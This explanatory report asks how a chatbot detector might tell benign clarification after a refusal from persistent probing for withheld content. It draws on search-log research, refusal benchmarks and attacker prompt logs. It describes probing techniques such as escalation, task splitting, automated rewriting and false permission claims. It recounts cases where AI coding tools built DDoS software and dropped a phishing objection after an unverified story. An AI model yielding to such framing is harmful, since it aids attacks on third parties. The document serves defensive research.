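A detector that measured only effort would group people who enjoy a long search with people who can't find what they want. On Pinterest, a website where people search for images and save the ones they like, one person searched for "guy proposing ideas", looked through more than 900 results, saved 27 of them, and reported enjoying the search. Another typed more than twenty queries looking for "curly hair dye" without finding a satisfactory result.

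Luo, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Modulation to Improve Struggle Detection in Web Search*, tried to correct for this with reversal theory, from psychology. According to the theory, people switch between a serious state, in which they want to reach a goal, and a playful one, in which they enjoy the activity for its own sake. The same amount of effort can be stressful in the serious state and exciting in the playful one. The researchers couldn't observe anyone's state, so they counted searches about health, jobs or money as serious, and searches about entertainment, art or beauty as playful.

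They then rescaled the measures of effort in playful sessions to match the serious ones. If $x$ is a measure such as the number of queries in a playful session, the rescaled value is

$$x' = \mu_s + \frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_p}\,(x-\mu_p),$$

where $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the measure in serious sessions, and $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are those in playful sessions. Suppose serious sessions average 5 queries with a standard deviation of 2, and playful ones average 10 with a standard deviation of 4. A playful session with 14 queries is one standard deviation above normal for its kind, so it counts as if it were a serious session with 7.

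The test used 2,157 sessions from a week in November 2020, of which assessors had labelled 601 as struggling. Always answering "not struggling" would have been right for 71% of the sessions on desktop computers. A classifier with the features from the 2014 Bing study was right for 84%, much as it had been on Bing, and rescaling raised this to 90%. The best classifier reached 94%. The later published version, *Improving searcher struggle detection via the reversal theory* (2024), reports average gains of about 5% in accuracy and 9% in precision, which is the share of flagged sessions that were struggling.

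Reversal theory also distinguishes conforming from rebellious states, and Luo and colleagues found no significant difference in effort between them. They measured rebelliousness by how varied and unusual a person's queries and clicks were, not by whether the person broke a website's rules, so the finding doesn't show that rule-breakers search like everyone else.

In chatbot conversations, the number of messages a user sends has to be compared with what is normal for that kind of task, and topic is only a rough guide to the user's state of mind. Someone planning a novel may send forty messages about a murder and enjoy all of them, while someone who asks four times about a medicine may be desperate. Judged by the raw count, the novelist would seem more persistent.

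### From failed searches to refused requests

None of these studies included requests that a system had refused on policy grounds, so applying their findings to Ruth and Carl is an inference. It depends on three premises:

1. A searcher who persists with one need is struggling, not exploring.
2. Someone who is probing a model for refused content has one unmet need.
3. A harmless user whom the model has misunderstood also has one unmet need.

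If these are all true, persistence distinguishes both Ruth and Carl from someone who is exploring, but it doesn't distinguish them from each other.

The search evidence supports the first premise, but only as a tendency. Struggling users stayed closer to their original query on average, but the best classifier in the Bing study misclassified nearly one session in five. Some exploring users keep returning to one point, and some struggling users try something completely different.

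The premise about probing is close to true by definition, but it concerns what the user needs, while the log studies measured what people typed. In search, what people type usually reflects what they need, but Carl has a reason to disguise his need. He might change all his words, or divide his request into smaller questions that each look harmless (task splitting). His messages could then become less like his first request, just as an exploring user's do, even though he wants the same address throughout.

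Some people also test a chatbot out of curiosity, asking for one prohibited thing after another to see which requests it refuses. They have no single unmet need, so their sessions would look more like exploring. A detector built to identify persistence with one need would tend to miss them, which may or may not concern the company.

*Beyond Clicks* gives an example that fits the misunderstood user almost exactly. Someone who wants maps of Louisiana types "la map", and the search engine returns maps of Los Angeles. The user soon types "louisiana map", which overlaps with the first query and is meant to find the same thing. Ruth is in much the same position when a chatbot mistakes her for someone like Carl, and she tries again because the first reply didn't help.

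The five-minute rule is of little use after a refusal. In search, it reveals failures the engine hadn't detected, but here the company already knows that the user didn't get what they asked for. Refusals are also usually short, so Ruth and Carl can both read one in a few seconds and reply immediately.

The argument can be made precise with Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds between two explanations. Let $P$ mean that the user is probing, $M$ that the model has misunderstood a harmless user, and $R$ that the user keeps returning to the same need. Then

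$$\frac{\Pr(P\mid R)}{\Pr(M\mid R)}=\frac{\Pr(P)}{\Pr(M)}\times\frac{\Pr(R\mid P)}{\Pr(R\mid M)}.$$

Suppose that 80% of probers and 80% of misunderstood users keep returning to the same need, but only 20% of exploring users do. The last fraction is then $0.8/0.8=1$, so seeing a user persist does not change the odds between Ruth's explanation and Carl's. It does raise the odds that the user is probing rather than exploring by a factor of $0.8/0.2=4$. A detector can therefore set aside a person who is refused an address and then asks why chatbots protect addresses, how data brokers obtain them, and how to remove their own.

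These percentages are invented, and the conclusion depends on the first two being about equal, which they may not be. Harmless users might give up sooner because they have other ways to get help, in which case a tenth attempt would be evidence of probing. Or they might persist longer because they are sure the refusal was a mistake. We can't tell which is true from search logs, because they don't contain an identifiable group of people trying to get past a refusal. The logs do show that persistence is common among people with no such aim. Until someone measures how long each group keeps trying after a refusal, persistence alone is not good evidence of intent.

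### Whether the kind of rewriting differs

Perhaps Ruth and Carl are equally persistent but rewrite their queries differently. A user clarifying a benign request adds new information, whereas a user who is probing may only reword the same request. If so, the type of change could distinguish the two even when their persistence doesn't.

*Beyond Clicks* analyzes 7,628 searches by 218 people, who rated their own searches as successful or unsuccessful, so the ratings did not depend on outside judges. About 90% of searches with one query succeeded, compared with 71% of those with five. Among searches of the same length, consecutive queries were more alike in failed searches, especially the last two. People who failed tended to express the same need in slightly different ways, while people who succeeded often picked up a new term along the way. For example, one user's final query contained "powerprep",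 a word from a page the user had just opened.

Odijk and colleagues found a similar pattern in the much larger Bing sample. Users added a term in 39% of rewrites in successful searches and 30% of those in unsuccessful ones. In unsuccessful searches, they more often replaced words, changed spelling or returned to an earlier query.

However, these differences separate successful searchers from unsuccessful ones, and both groups were equally innocent. A searcher who adds a good new term has usually learned something from the results. Users often learn very little from a refusal, so a misunderstood user may look like an unsuccessful searcher for as long as the model keeps refusing. Treating repetitive rewording as a sign of probing would then penalise the users whom the model had served worst.

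The difference is also small. Suppose, generously, that the same percentages applied to users after a refusal, with misunderstood users adding terms in 39% of their rewrites and probers in 30%. A rewrite that added terms would then multiply the odds that the user was harmless by $0.39/0.30=1.3$, raising a 50% probability to about 57%. Several rewrites would provide more evidence, but less than multiplying the ratios would suggest, because one person's rewrites tend to resemble each other.

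The type of rewriting also varies with the task. *Analysis and Evaluation of Query Reformulations in Different Task Types* reports an experiment in which 48 people most often narrowed their queries in simple tasks and most often substituted words in tasks with several parallel parts. In the 2021 field study by Chen and colleagues, 17% of query changes kept the same meaning in different words when people were searching for a task, compared with 9% when they were searching out of interest. A detector that ignored the task could easily mistake someone rewording queries to finish an ordinary task for someone trying to extract refused content.

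Most importantly, the form of an edit can be misleading about its purpose. The user who changed "la map" to "louisiana map" added no words, and a program would record a substitution or an expanded abbreviation, but the change completely cleared up the misunderstanding. If Carl repeats his request for the address and attaches a borrowed story about court papers, the same program would record a large addition, and judging by the type of edit, he would look like the one who was clarifying.

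"Louisiana" is a clarification because it changes which answer would be right. Ruth's explanation is one too, because it makes a process server the right suggestion. That suggestion wouldn't satisfy Carl, even if he had told the same story word for word. Their responses to the suggestion are therefore likely to be better evidence than the story.

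## Benign clarification after a refusal

A benign clarification has to add information about a harmless need, so politeness, length or new wording alone isn't enough. Ruth's mention of court papers qualifies. If she instead writes "Why not?" or asks for the address in other words, she gives the model no new information.

*Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) divides follow-ups into seven types, called user moves. Only the first three count as benign clarifications. The invented examples below show what Ruth might write.

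| Group | Move | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign clarification | Justification | Explains the purpose without asking again | "I have court papers that he needs to receive." |
| Benign clarification | Re-asking | Asks again and includes the purpose | "How do I find out where to have court papers delivered to him?" |
| Benign clarification | Context switching | Asks about a related topic that serves the same purpose | "What does a process server do?" |
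| Challenge | Pushback | Objects to the refusal | "That's ridiculous." |
| Challenge | Rephrasing | Makes the same request in other words | "Where is he living these days?" |
| Non-contentful | Delaying | Hesitates | "Hmm, let me think." |
| Non-contentful | Backchannel | Acknowledges the reply | "I see." |

Context switching fits the definition least well, because the user gives no reason. It still counts, since asking about process servers indicates what help would be enough. But attackers who split up a task also send harmless-looking questions on related topics, so this is probably the clarification a detector would most easily mistake for an attack.

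Pushback can contain information too. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a user who asked about impersonating a celebrity online denies wanting to scam anyone and points out that parody accounts are common. This complaint also hints at a purpose. Real messages will often mix complaint and clarification in this way, and a detector that looked only for complaints would miss the clarification.

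### How much a clarification helps

Zheng and colleagues used these moves to build CarryOnBench, a test of whether models become more helpful once a user explains a harmless purpose. It has 398 requests that look harmful, each paired with a legitimate reason for asking. For example, the user who wants to impersonate a celebrity is taking a course in social media marketing. The reasons came from an earlier dataset, CASE-Bench, for which 21 people judged whether each request was safe in the situation described.

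A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the user's follow-ups from a script that fixed the order of the moves. The researchers ran the resulting 5,970 conversations with each of 14 models. Each conversation had two to six user messages. Two thirds of the conversations included at least one benign clarification. In the rest, the user only challenged the refusal or sent messages such as "I see".

To measure helpfulness, the researchers wrote a checklist for each request, with an average of 18 pieces of information that would serve the harmless purpose. A conversation's score is

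$$U=\frac{\text{number of items covered by at least one reply}}{\text{number of items on the checklist}}.$$

Suppose the first reply covers 3 of 18 items, and the second covers 7, including 2 that the first already covered. The score rises from $3/18$ (17%) to $8/18$ (44%).

The first reply covered 10.5% to 37.6% of the checklist, depending on the model. Coverage reached 37.0% to 75.2% in conversations with benign clarifications, compared with 15.3% to 49.6% in those without. When the researchers stated the purpose in the first message, a single reply covered about 25% to 72%. The models therefore could have provided much of the information from the start but withheld it because the purpose was missing.

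Thirteen of the 14 models covered more of the checklist when the user clarified the request over a conversation than when the user explained everything at the start and got a single reply. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the context that builds up during a conversation. Some of the difference must also come from the scoring, because a model that replies several times has more chances to cover an item.

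Each additional clarification raised the score by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, or about two items on a typical checklist, after adjusting for the first reply and the length of the conversation. Replies to a justification scored 16.4 points above the model's average, replies to a re-asked question 14.9 points above, and replies to context switching 8.6 points above. Replies to a challenge scored 7.1 points below average.

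Replies to hesitations and acknowledgements scored lowest, about 15 or 16 points below average. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models become more cautious when users disengage. A simpler explanation is that a user who says "I see" isn't asking for anything, so a normal reply contains little information.

### The risk of accepting an explanation

Clarifications also led the models to produce more harmful content. Another language model rated each reply from 1 to 5 against a usage policy, and the researchers counted a conversation as harmful if any reply scored 4 or more. The increase varied by model, as the results for six of them show.

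| Model | Checklist covered, first reply | Checklist covered, with clarifications | Harmful, first reply | Harmful, with clarifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 49.9% | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 65.4% | 4.3% | 22.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5% | 52.5% | 5.6% | 28.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.2% | 37.0% | 13.9% | 31.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 57.4% | 18.1% | 51.6% |
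| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 75.2% | 9.4% | 65.0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 gained about 30 points in helpfulness, while its rate of harmful conversations rose by only four points. Qwen3-Next-80B gained 45 points in helpfulness, but nearly two thirds of its conversations contained something harmful.

The scoring method also accounts for part of this increase. Each conversation gets the harm score of its most harmful reply, so extra replies can raise the score but never lower it. On average, harm scores rose by 0.2 to 1.8 points even in conversations without clarifications, compared with 0.6 to 2.4 points in conversations with them.

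Re-asking raised the harm score of the next reply by 0.84 points relative to the model's average, while giving a justification raised it by 0.32. Both kinds of clarification made the replies about equally helpful, so in these simulations it was safer for users to explain their purpose and leave open what the model should offer than to ask again.

The researchers had filtered the checklists to remove items that could help someone cause harm. A higher checklist score should therefore mostly reflect information that would be safe to give even if the user were lying, like the suggestion to hire a process server. A higher harm score is more worrying because it means the explanation led the model to provide something it should have withheld. Claude Haiku 4.5's results suggest that a model can respond to an explanation it can't verify by offering much of the safe information without much of the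 harmful information.

A firm refusal at the start gave little lasting protection. Conversations that began with one ended with about the same average harm score (3.0 to 3.3) as those in which the model helped from the start. If Carl repeats Ruth's explanation word for word, he can expect the same change in the model's replies.

CarryOnBench can't show how often someone like Carl would do so, because all of its simulated users have harmless purposes by design. It also doesn't measure how often harmless users or attackers give an explanation, and a company would need both rates to decide how much an explanation should reduce suspicion.

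The simulated messages may also differ from what people really write. Most human raters considered 82% of them natural, but the raters agreed little more than chance would predict.

### What real users do after a refusal

Users dislike refusals, especially those on ethical grounds. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time. Refusals that cited a technical limit, such as having no access to live data, won 16% of the time. Refusals that cited ethics or safety won 8% of the time overall, and only 4% when the other model gave an ordinary answer.

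Many of these users may have had harmless purposes. OpenAI's moderation software flagged only 30% of the prompts that models refused on ethical grounds, and the others included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. But an unflagged prompt isn't necessarily harmless. Pasch also studied only single exchanges, so the votes can't show what users would have written next.

Dissatisfaction is also poor evidence of intent, so an angry reply to a refusal reveals little about whether the user is more like Ruth or Carl. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues asked 480 people to evaluate replies to requests made for various reasons. The way the model responded had a large effect on how people perceived the reply, and the user's motivation had almost none. Giving general information without actionable details reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat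 refusal.

Interviews can help explain why some harmless users don't clarify. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 people about refusals in mental health conversations and interviewed 16 people, six users and ten professionals. One user told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, and it replied that it couldn't give medical advice. He no longer felt that it was on his side and worried about how his information might be used. A user like him could easily explain what he meant, but he may not want to reveal anything more.

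Several participants wanted the chatbot to check what they meant before refusing. The same user suggested that it restate his message and ask whether it had understood. This is different from asking about his intent, which OpenAI tells its models not to do when deciding whether to comply. For example, a chatbot can ask whether "la" means Los Angeles or Louisiana without making the user justify wanting a map.

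One of the professionals considered a user who asks where to buy methamphetamine. She said a clinician would ask what the person hoped to get from it, and might learn that a landlord had offered to accept the drug instead of rent. The person would then really need help with housing, which a chatbot could provide while still refusing to say where to buy drugs.

Some users came to accept the refusal, and one switched to Gemini. The participants were a small group of Americans who had volunteered to discuss their experiences, so their accounts can't show how common these reactions are.

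Public chat logs are large, but refusals are rare in them. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports that refusals made up about 2.5% of sampled replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with many different models, and under 1% in WildChat. Refusals were no more common before negative feedback than elsewhere. Most complaints and rephrased requests in these logs are therefore reactions to answers that users found unsatisfactory, so a detector has to identify a refusal before it can interpret the next message.

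Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, provides the most direct evidence about what users do after a refusal. Chatbot responses are partly random, so a model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev used this variation to estimate how a refusal affects whether the user writes again. The study covered 15 models and used prompts from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M that a moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky.

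Kireyev obtained reasonably precise estimates for 13 combinations of a model and a set of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal made the user less likely to write again, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. A simple comparison of refused and answered users can greatly exaggerate the effect, because people who send risky prompts are more likely to leave anyway. For one model, Koala-13b, the gap shrank from 21 points to 3 after adjustment.

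Kireyev also had a language model classify the next message from users who did write again.

| Next message | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retry or rephrasing | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Jailbreak tactics or escalation | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| New topic | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complaint | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Thanks or small talk | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Other | 1.5% | 0.8% |

The percentages leave out empty messages, which made up 13% of follow-ups to a refusal and 0.7% of follow-ups to an answer. An empty message makes the model reply again, so it can work as a retry with no words for a detector to compare.

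The first row is hard to interpret. It is unlikely that 83% of users who got an answer were dissatisfied and tried again, so the category probably also includes people who were continuing the same request. The second row is clearer, and suggests that refusals prompt some users to try harder to get around the model's restrictions. Even so, four in five of the non-empty messages after a refusal were not attempts to do this.

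The table has no category for benign clarifications. "It's for serving court papers" might count as a retry, or as a jailbreak tactic if the classifier took it for a cover story. No log study appears to have counted how many refused users give a reason, let alone how many of the reasons are true. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) notes that researchers who study users' reactions to refusals have also paid little attention to how often users encounter them.

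Counts of this kind also miss users who try again in a new conversation. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) traced how WildChat users revised their prompts for stories. When they could identify an earlier version of a prompt, it was in a different conversation 94% of the time. They ignored changes that users requested within a chat, so the figure would be lower for follow-ups in general. But some users who seemed to leave after a refusal may have clarified their request in a new conversation.

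### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose Ruth asks for the address three times in different words and never explains herself. Her messages are by definition persistent probing, not benign clarification, because she still wants the content that the model withheld. The term "persistent probing" therefore can't imply bad intentions, and a detector could recognise it perfectly and still flag Ruth.

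A harmless user can also be sensible to ask again. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers repeated harmless prompts that six models had refused, sending each one four more times unchanged. Depending on the model, 2% to 15% of the prompts received at least one answer, or about 22% to 34% under a looser rule for what counted as a refusal. A user who has learned that repetition sometimes works may see no reason to explain anything.

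Suppose Ruth doesn't want a chatbot company to know that she is involved in a lawsuit. She could instead ask, "Can someone deliver a letter to him without telling me where he lives?" This gives no reason, but it is a benign clarification because it shows that she doesn't need the address. A detector that looked only for stated reasons would miss it, and would pressure people to disclose private matters to avoid suspicion. Users who neither explain nor change their request aren't suspect for their silence, but they are harder to help because they haven't given the model anything new to consider.

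Someone writing in a second language may clarify a request by changing a single word. In Spanish, *explotar* can mean either to blow something up or to operate a mine, so a Spanish speaker might ask, "How can we explode the old mine on our land?" and, after a refusal, change "explode" to "operate". The corrected question calls for an answer about permits and equipment instead of explosives. However, a program that compares wording would record one substitution, and a reviewer might see it as an attempt to hide a dangerous request behind a milder word. If the user is satisfied with an answer about permits and equipment, the correction was probably genuine.

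People with limited English might need several attempts to express what a fluent speaker could explain in one, and a detector that counted attempts would penalise them. Neither CarryOnBench nor Kireyev's study tests this case well. Kireyev included only conversations that began in English, and Zheng and colleagues told CarryOnBench's simulated users to write casually, with contractions and colloquialisms.

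The most difficult case is Carl using Ruth's story. He writes that he needs to serve court papers, which is plausible and would be a benign clarification if it were true. His actual need isn't harmless, but a detector can recognise only that his message looks like a clarification. Real attackers make false claims, including claims that they have permission.

The model can still suggest that Carl use a process server, and his response may reveal more than his story did. If he says he would rather deliver the papers himself and asks for the address again, his refusal of help that would have met his stated need is some evidence against his story. Ruth might give the same answer, though, because she can't afford a process server. If the model then suggests a cheaper way to have the papers served without the user learning the address, Ruth has a reason to accept, but Carl still doesn't because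 he wants the address itself.

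## Persistent probing for refused content

Carl turns down the suggestion of a process server and asks for the address again. His messages are persistent probing because he still wants the same thing, though he may have changed his wording and his reasons several times. One way to test a message is to imagine a full answer to it. Carl is still seeking what the model withheld if that answer would contain the address or a useful part of it, such as the street, but not if it would contain only the name of a process server.

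Probing also has to follow a refusal. Someone who disguises a request from the beginning and gets an answer has evaded the policy, but a detector has no refused request to compare with later messages. Such cases may be common. Deshmukh and colleagues grouped WildChat story prompts into families of related versions, and in 83% of the families that contained a jailbreak prompt, the opening prompt was one. The true share may be lower because they matched prompts by the wording near the beginning, so a user who put a long jailbreak text in front of a refused prompt could have appeared to start a new family.

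### Five patterns in a log

Persistent probing can take at least five forms, and one log may contain several of them.

| Pattern | What Carl's log might show | Closest search behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Restating | He asks for the address again, in the same words or different ones | Repeating or rewording a failed query |
| Reframing | He asks again and adds a purpose or a claim of permission | Adding a term to a query |
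| Gradual escalation | He starts with general questions and gets closer to the address each time | An exploring session |
| Task splitting | He asks questions that each look harmless but together would locate the man | Several goals within one mission |
| Automated iteration | A program sends many versions of the request | Repeated queries sent by software |

A user who repeats a prompt after a refusal is usually making a new attempt, whereas many repeated searches are returns to a familiar page. Among sensitive story prompts, Deshmukh and colleagues found that 17% of prompts after a refusal repeated the same text within two hours, compared with 8% after other replies. For the average user, about 36% of these repeats escaped refusal. Some users tried again both in the same conversation and in a new one. They succeeded 28% of the time in a new conversation and 7% of the time in the same one,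 so a detector that keeps no record across conversations would miss the more successful attempts.

How often users restate a refused request varies widely between groups. In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations, Kireyev found that 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty, and these often produced the refused content. In every other set, at most 5.5% were empty. Of the messages after a refusal in the GPT-3.5 set that contained text, 78% retried or escalated the request. Kireyev attributes this to an unusually persistent group of users rather than to the model.

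Reframing a request resembles adding a search term, but the added words serve a different purpose. The searcher who changed "la map" to "louisiana map" was correcting the search engine, whereas Carl adds a story about court papers only to get the same address. Search logs contain little like Carl's story, because searchers have no reason to tell an ordinary search engine why they deserve a result.

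Escalation is easy to confuse with exploring because both move steadily away from the first request. Unlike an exploring user, an escalating user has a fixed goal from the start but hasn't yet mentioned it. Attack researchers automated this pattern in 2024 with a method called Crescendo. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, ran it against a small Llama model with 200 harmful aims. It succeeded with 149, and the other 51 runs ended in technical errors. The successful conversations averaged only three user messages, fewer than the typical exploring session in the Bing study. If escalation works this quickly, the user never looks persistent and may never be refused.

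An attacker splits a task into smaller requests because the model would refuse the whole. The hiker in Klinkner and Jones's patent also made several searches, for trails and parks, as part of one plan, but each search was useful on its own and the hiker would presumably have been happy with one page that covered everything. Honest programmers also divide their work into small requests, so splitting alone is weak evidence of an attack. Recognizing the purpose requires putting the pieces together, which is difficult if they are in different conversations or accounts.

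Automated iteration has the oldest counterpart, since software probably produced some of the one-second repeats in the AOL log. Unlike a program that repeats a search, which may not react to the results, an attacking program uses each refusal to revise its next request. In a 2023 method called PAIR, one model rewrote a request in response to another model's replies, and typically succeeded in about twenty queries.

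Harmless software can also respond to refusals by sending more requests. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested AI agents that answer questions using a search tool, and made the tool refuse. The average number of searches by one agent, Search-R1, rose from 2.9 to 4.6 in one test and from 3.5 to 5.2 in another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 2.2 to 4.3, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 2.3. A rapid series of reworded requests is therefore poor evidence of an attack, although it is good evidence that software is sending them.

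### Prompt logs from attackers' machines

Outsiders rarely see how real attackers respond to a refusal. In August 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, published an analysis of prompt logs from attackers' machines. AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor leave these logs on users' computers.

Most of the time, attackers claimed to have permission and the model complied. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or trickery. Some attackers said they owned the equipment, and others said they were taking part in a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report security flaws. Nobody checked these claims. One attacker saved a general claim of authorization in the model's memory so that it applied to every later session. A detector reading one of those later conversations would find no attempt at persuasion, because it had happened earlier.

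One user wanted software for a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which floods a target with traffic from many machines at once. The user claimed to be testing the defences of a home network, and after some discussion of the target, the model built the basic attack software for the user. The user then complained that bots weren't connecting properly and mentioned Android televisions, nearly 2,000 of which already seemed to be under the user's control. Only then did the model begin to object, and it kept objecting as the user repeatedly insisted that the devices were the user's own virtual machines.

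The user's repeated insistence is the part of this log that most resembles persistent probing, but it came after the model had already caused the harm. A detector that only started counting after a refusal would have been too late to prevent it. The earlier warning sign was that the details didn't fit the user's story, because 2,000 televisions is an implausible number for a home.

A second user was building a system to send real emails to old addresses and record which addresses still worked. The emails posed as account updates from a website called Tubely. When the user asked whether the plan was legal, the model objected that many of the recipients had never signed up with Tubely, and called the emails "phishing-adjacent". The user disputed the legal point. The model conceded part of the argument but kept its main objection.

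Then the user claimed that the addresses belonged to Tubely's own former members. The model reversed its position and concluded that "the ethical question evaporates". It also suggested an innocent reason, which the user hadn't offered, for why the files carried the names of other businesses.

The message that led the model to drop its refusal was phrased as a clarification. It was short, didn't repeat the request, and would have answered the objection if it had been true. A detector that looks for repeated rewording would not have flagged it. Elsewhere in the log, the user had described the same files as lists of other companies' customers, which was evidence that the clarification was false.

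Models sometimes kept refusing. In one set of 64 sessions, a model refused to attack a live website without written authorization, although in other sessions a remark such as "it's my own site" came shortly before active attacks. Another attacker spent a long time trying to persuade a model to continue, then switched to an uncensored model that did the work. To the company that ran the first model, the attacker would have appeared to accept the refusal.

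Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios, for *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, that the attackers had exposed these logs by mistake. More careful attackers are less likely to appear in them, and may use subtler methods. Talos chose its cases to show a range of activity, and doesn't report how many requests the models refused or how many people gave up after one refusal. We can conclude that a bare claim of permission often works, but we can't tell how often attackers need anything more. Because the logs include few honest users, we also can't use them to judge how much suspicion such a claim deserves.

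### What people do after a blocked search

The best counts come from research on searches for child sexual abuse material. Some websites block these searches and display a warning, a rare case of a search engine refusing a request on policy grounds.

*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024), a University of Tasmania study, examined warnings on the pornography website Pornhub in the United Kingdom. When someone searched for a banned term, the site displayed a warning and a simple chatbot that referred people to a helpline. Between May 2022 and April 2023, about 2.18 million sessions triggered at least one warning. About 18% of those sessions triggered more than one.

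The study also counts how many sessions triggered each number of warnings, so we can calculate how often a session continued after each warning.

| Warnings so far | Sessions that got this far | Share that triggered another |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,178,513 | 18% |
| 2 | 394,420 | 29% |
| 3 | 115,014 | 40% |
| 4 | 46,379 | 43% |
| 5 | 20,132 | 52% |
| 6 | 10,407 | 54% |

The share rises at every step, as it did in the struggling searches that Odijk and colleagues studied, probably because the less determined people had already stopped. Only about 3,400 sessions, or 0.16%, triggered eight or more warnings. Scanlan and colleagues found that the sessions with the most warnings had less varied searches and a higher proportion of banned ones, as one would expect from people who kept looking for the same thing. Sessions with ten warnings still averaged 115 searches, so most of the searches in them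 did not trigger a warning.

The 18% figure depends heavily on what counts as a session. The site recognised returning visitors by a cookie, a small file in the browser. Sessions with a single warning lasted 15 days on average, so many of the repeat searches may have come days after the first. But anyone who used private browsing or a second device would have appeared as a new visitor.

Only 8% of sessions that began with a banned search triggered a second warning, compared with 24% of the others, although visitors who start this way might be expected to be the most determined. Their sessions were also far shorter. Scanlan and colleagues suggest that these visitors may have used private browsing more, in which case the site often lost track of them before it could detect another attempt.

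The warnings also depended on wording. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, a child protection charity that worked on the project, the site had a list of more than 28,000 banned terms. A person who found a term that wasn't on the list or moved to another website would count as having stopped. Some banned terms were ambiguous, so the warned sessions also included people looking for something else. Since the study had no data from before the warnings began, it can't show how many people would have stopped anyway.

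Google's system depends less on exact words, because it uses classifiers trained to recognise what a query is seeking, supplemented by keyword lists. In *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026) studied what happened when Google replaced a warning about reporting illegal material with one that emphasised consequences and offered help. They compared about 697,000 sessions in nine countries that got the new warning with 372,000 in five countries that had no warning at either time. With the new warning, the share of sessions with a second query for such material was 3.8 percentage points lower than they would have expected without the change. This figure compares the new warning with the old one, so the effect of having any warning could be larger.

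Umbach and colleagues also noticed an anomaly about five weeks after the launch. Police in Denmark had arrested a former politician over abuse material, and people following the story probably typed queries that the classifier flagged. Most would have searched once and had no reason to search again. In the data, these readers look just like people who wanted the material but changed their minds.

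A randomised experiment gives clearer evidence that warnings deter people. Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, found that 60% of participants tried to enter a website when they saw no warning, compared with 43% when they saw a text warning and 38% when the warning included an animation. However, the website had a single entrance and no request to reword, so the experiment could not test whether warnings stop people from rephrasing.

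*Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine warning messages on Ahmia, a search engine for the dark web, where users are largely anonymous. Ahmia blocked 3.1 million of 19.6 million searches during the study. Some messages led more people to click a link to a self-help programme, but none measurably changed the proportion of searches that were banned. Ahmia doesn't track individuals, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the same people were searching again.

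Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026) reports on a related survey of more than 6,000 people who had looked for such material. Three in four of those who had seen a warning said they had reflected on or changed their behaviour. That figure includes people who only thought about their behaviour and did not change it.

If chatbot users behave like the searchers in these studies, most will stop soon after a refusal and a small group will continue for a long time. But users can sometimes persuade a chatbot, while a searcher who explains that he has permission gets the same warning, because a list of banned terms triggers it. The studies therefore provide evidence about giving up and restating, but almost none about reframing. The warnings also concern material that is illegal to possess. A person whom a chatbot has misunderstood has much less reason to be deterred, and may keep trying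 for longer.

### Why the form of a follow-up is weak evidence

Zheng and colleagues assigned seven moves to harmless users, and justification and rephrasing are the two that also stand out in the attackers' logs. Friendliness doesn't separate harmless users from attackers either. Liu and colleagues found that many of the WildChat prompts that drew praise from the user were jailbreak attempts in which the user encouraged the model to go further.

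A detector could check whether a user's requests fit their stated purpose, as two bug bounty cases from Talos show. One user gave the model a file listing which systems the company had agreed to let people test, which were off limits, and what kinds of testing it allowed. Talos judged this user to be a legitimate researcher. Another user asked for serious flaws of any kind, repeated the words "bug bounty" when the model objected, and eventually asked it to plant a back door, a hidden way into the target's system. Both users gave the same justification, but reporting a flaw doesn't require planting a back door.

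Sometimes permission determines whether a request is acceptable, so someone has to check the user's claim or at least compare it with the rest of the log. If the Tubely addresses really had belonged to former members, the model's main objection would have failed, even though the user would have been asking for the same help. Ruth's case is easier because the model withholds the address whatever her reason, so a detector doesn't have to know whether the court papers exist.

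## Session signals and whether they survive a change of wording

Carl can keep rewording his request, so a detector needs something that stays the same when the words change. It can use session-level signals, which are measured over several requests and can't be seen in any single one. The table lists eight candidates, and its last column gives what Carl would have to do or give up to hide each signal while still trying to get the address.

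| Signal | What the detector looks for | Harmless look-alike | What hiding it costs Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests after a refusal | Further requests for the content that the model withheld | Ruth asks three times because the model keeps misunderstanding her | Fewer tries, or the trouble of starting afresh elsewhere |
| Word overlap | Words in common with the refused request | A question about process servers that names the same person | A few synonyms and pronouns |
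| Embedding similarity | How close a language model places the new message to the refused request in meaning | Any harmless question on the same subject | Some extra text or a change of angle |
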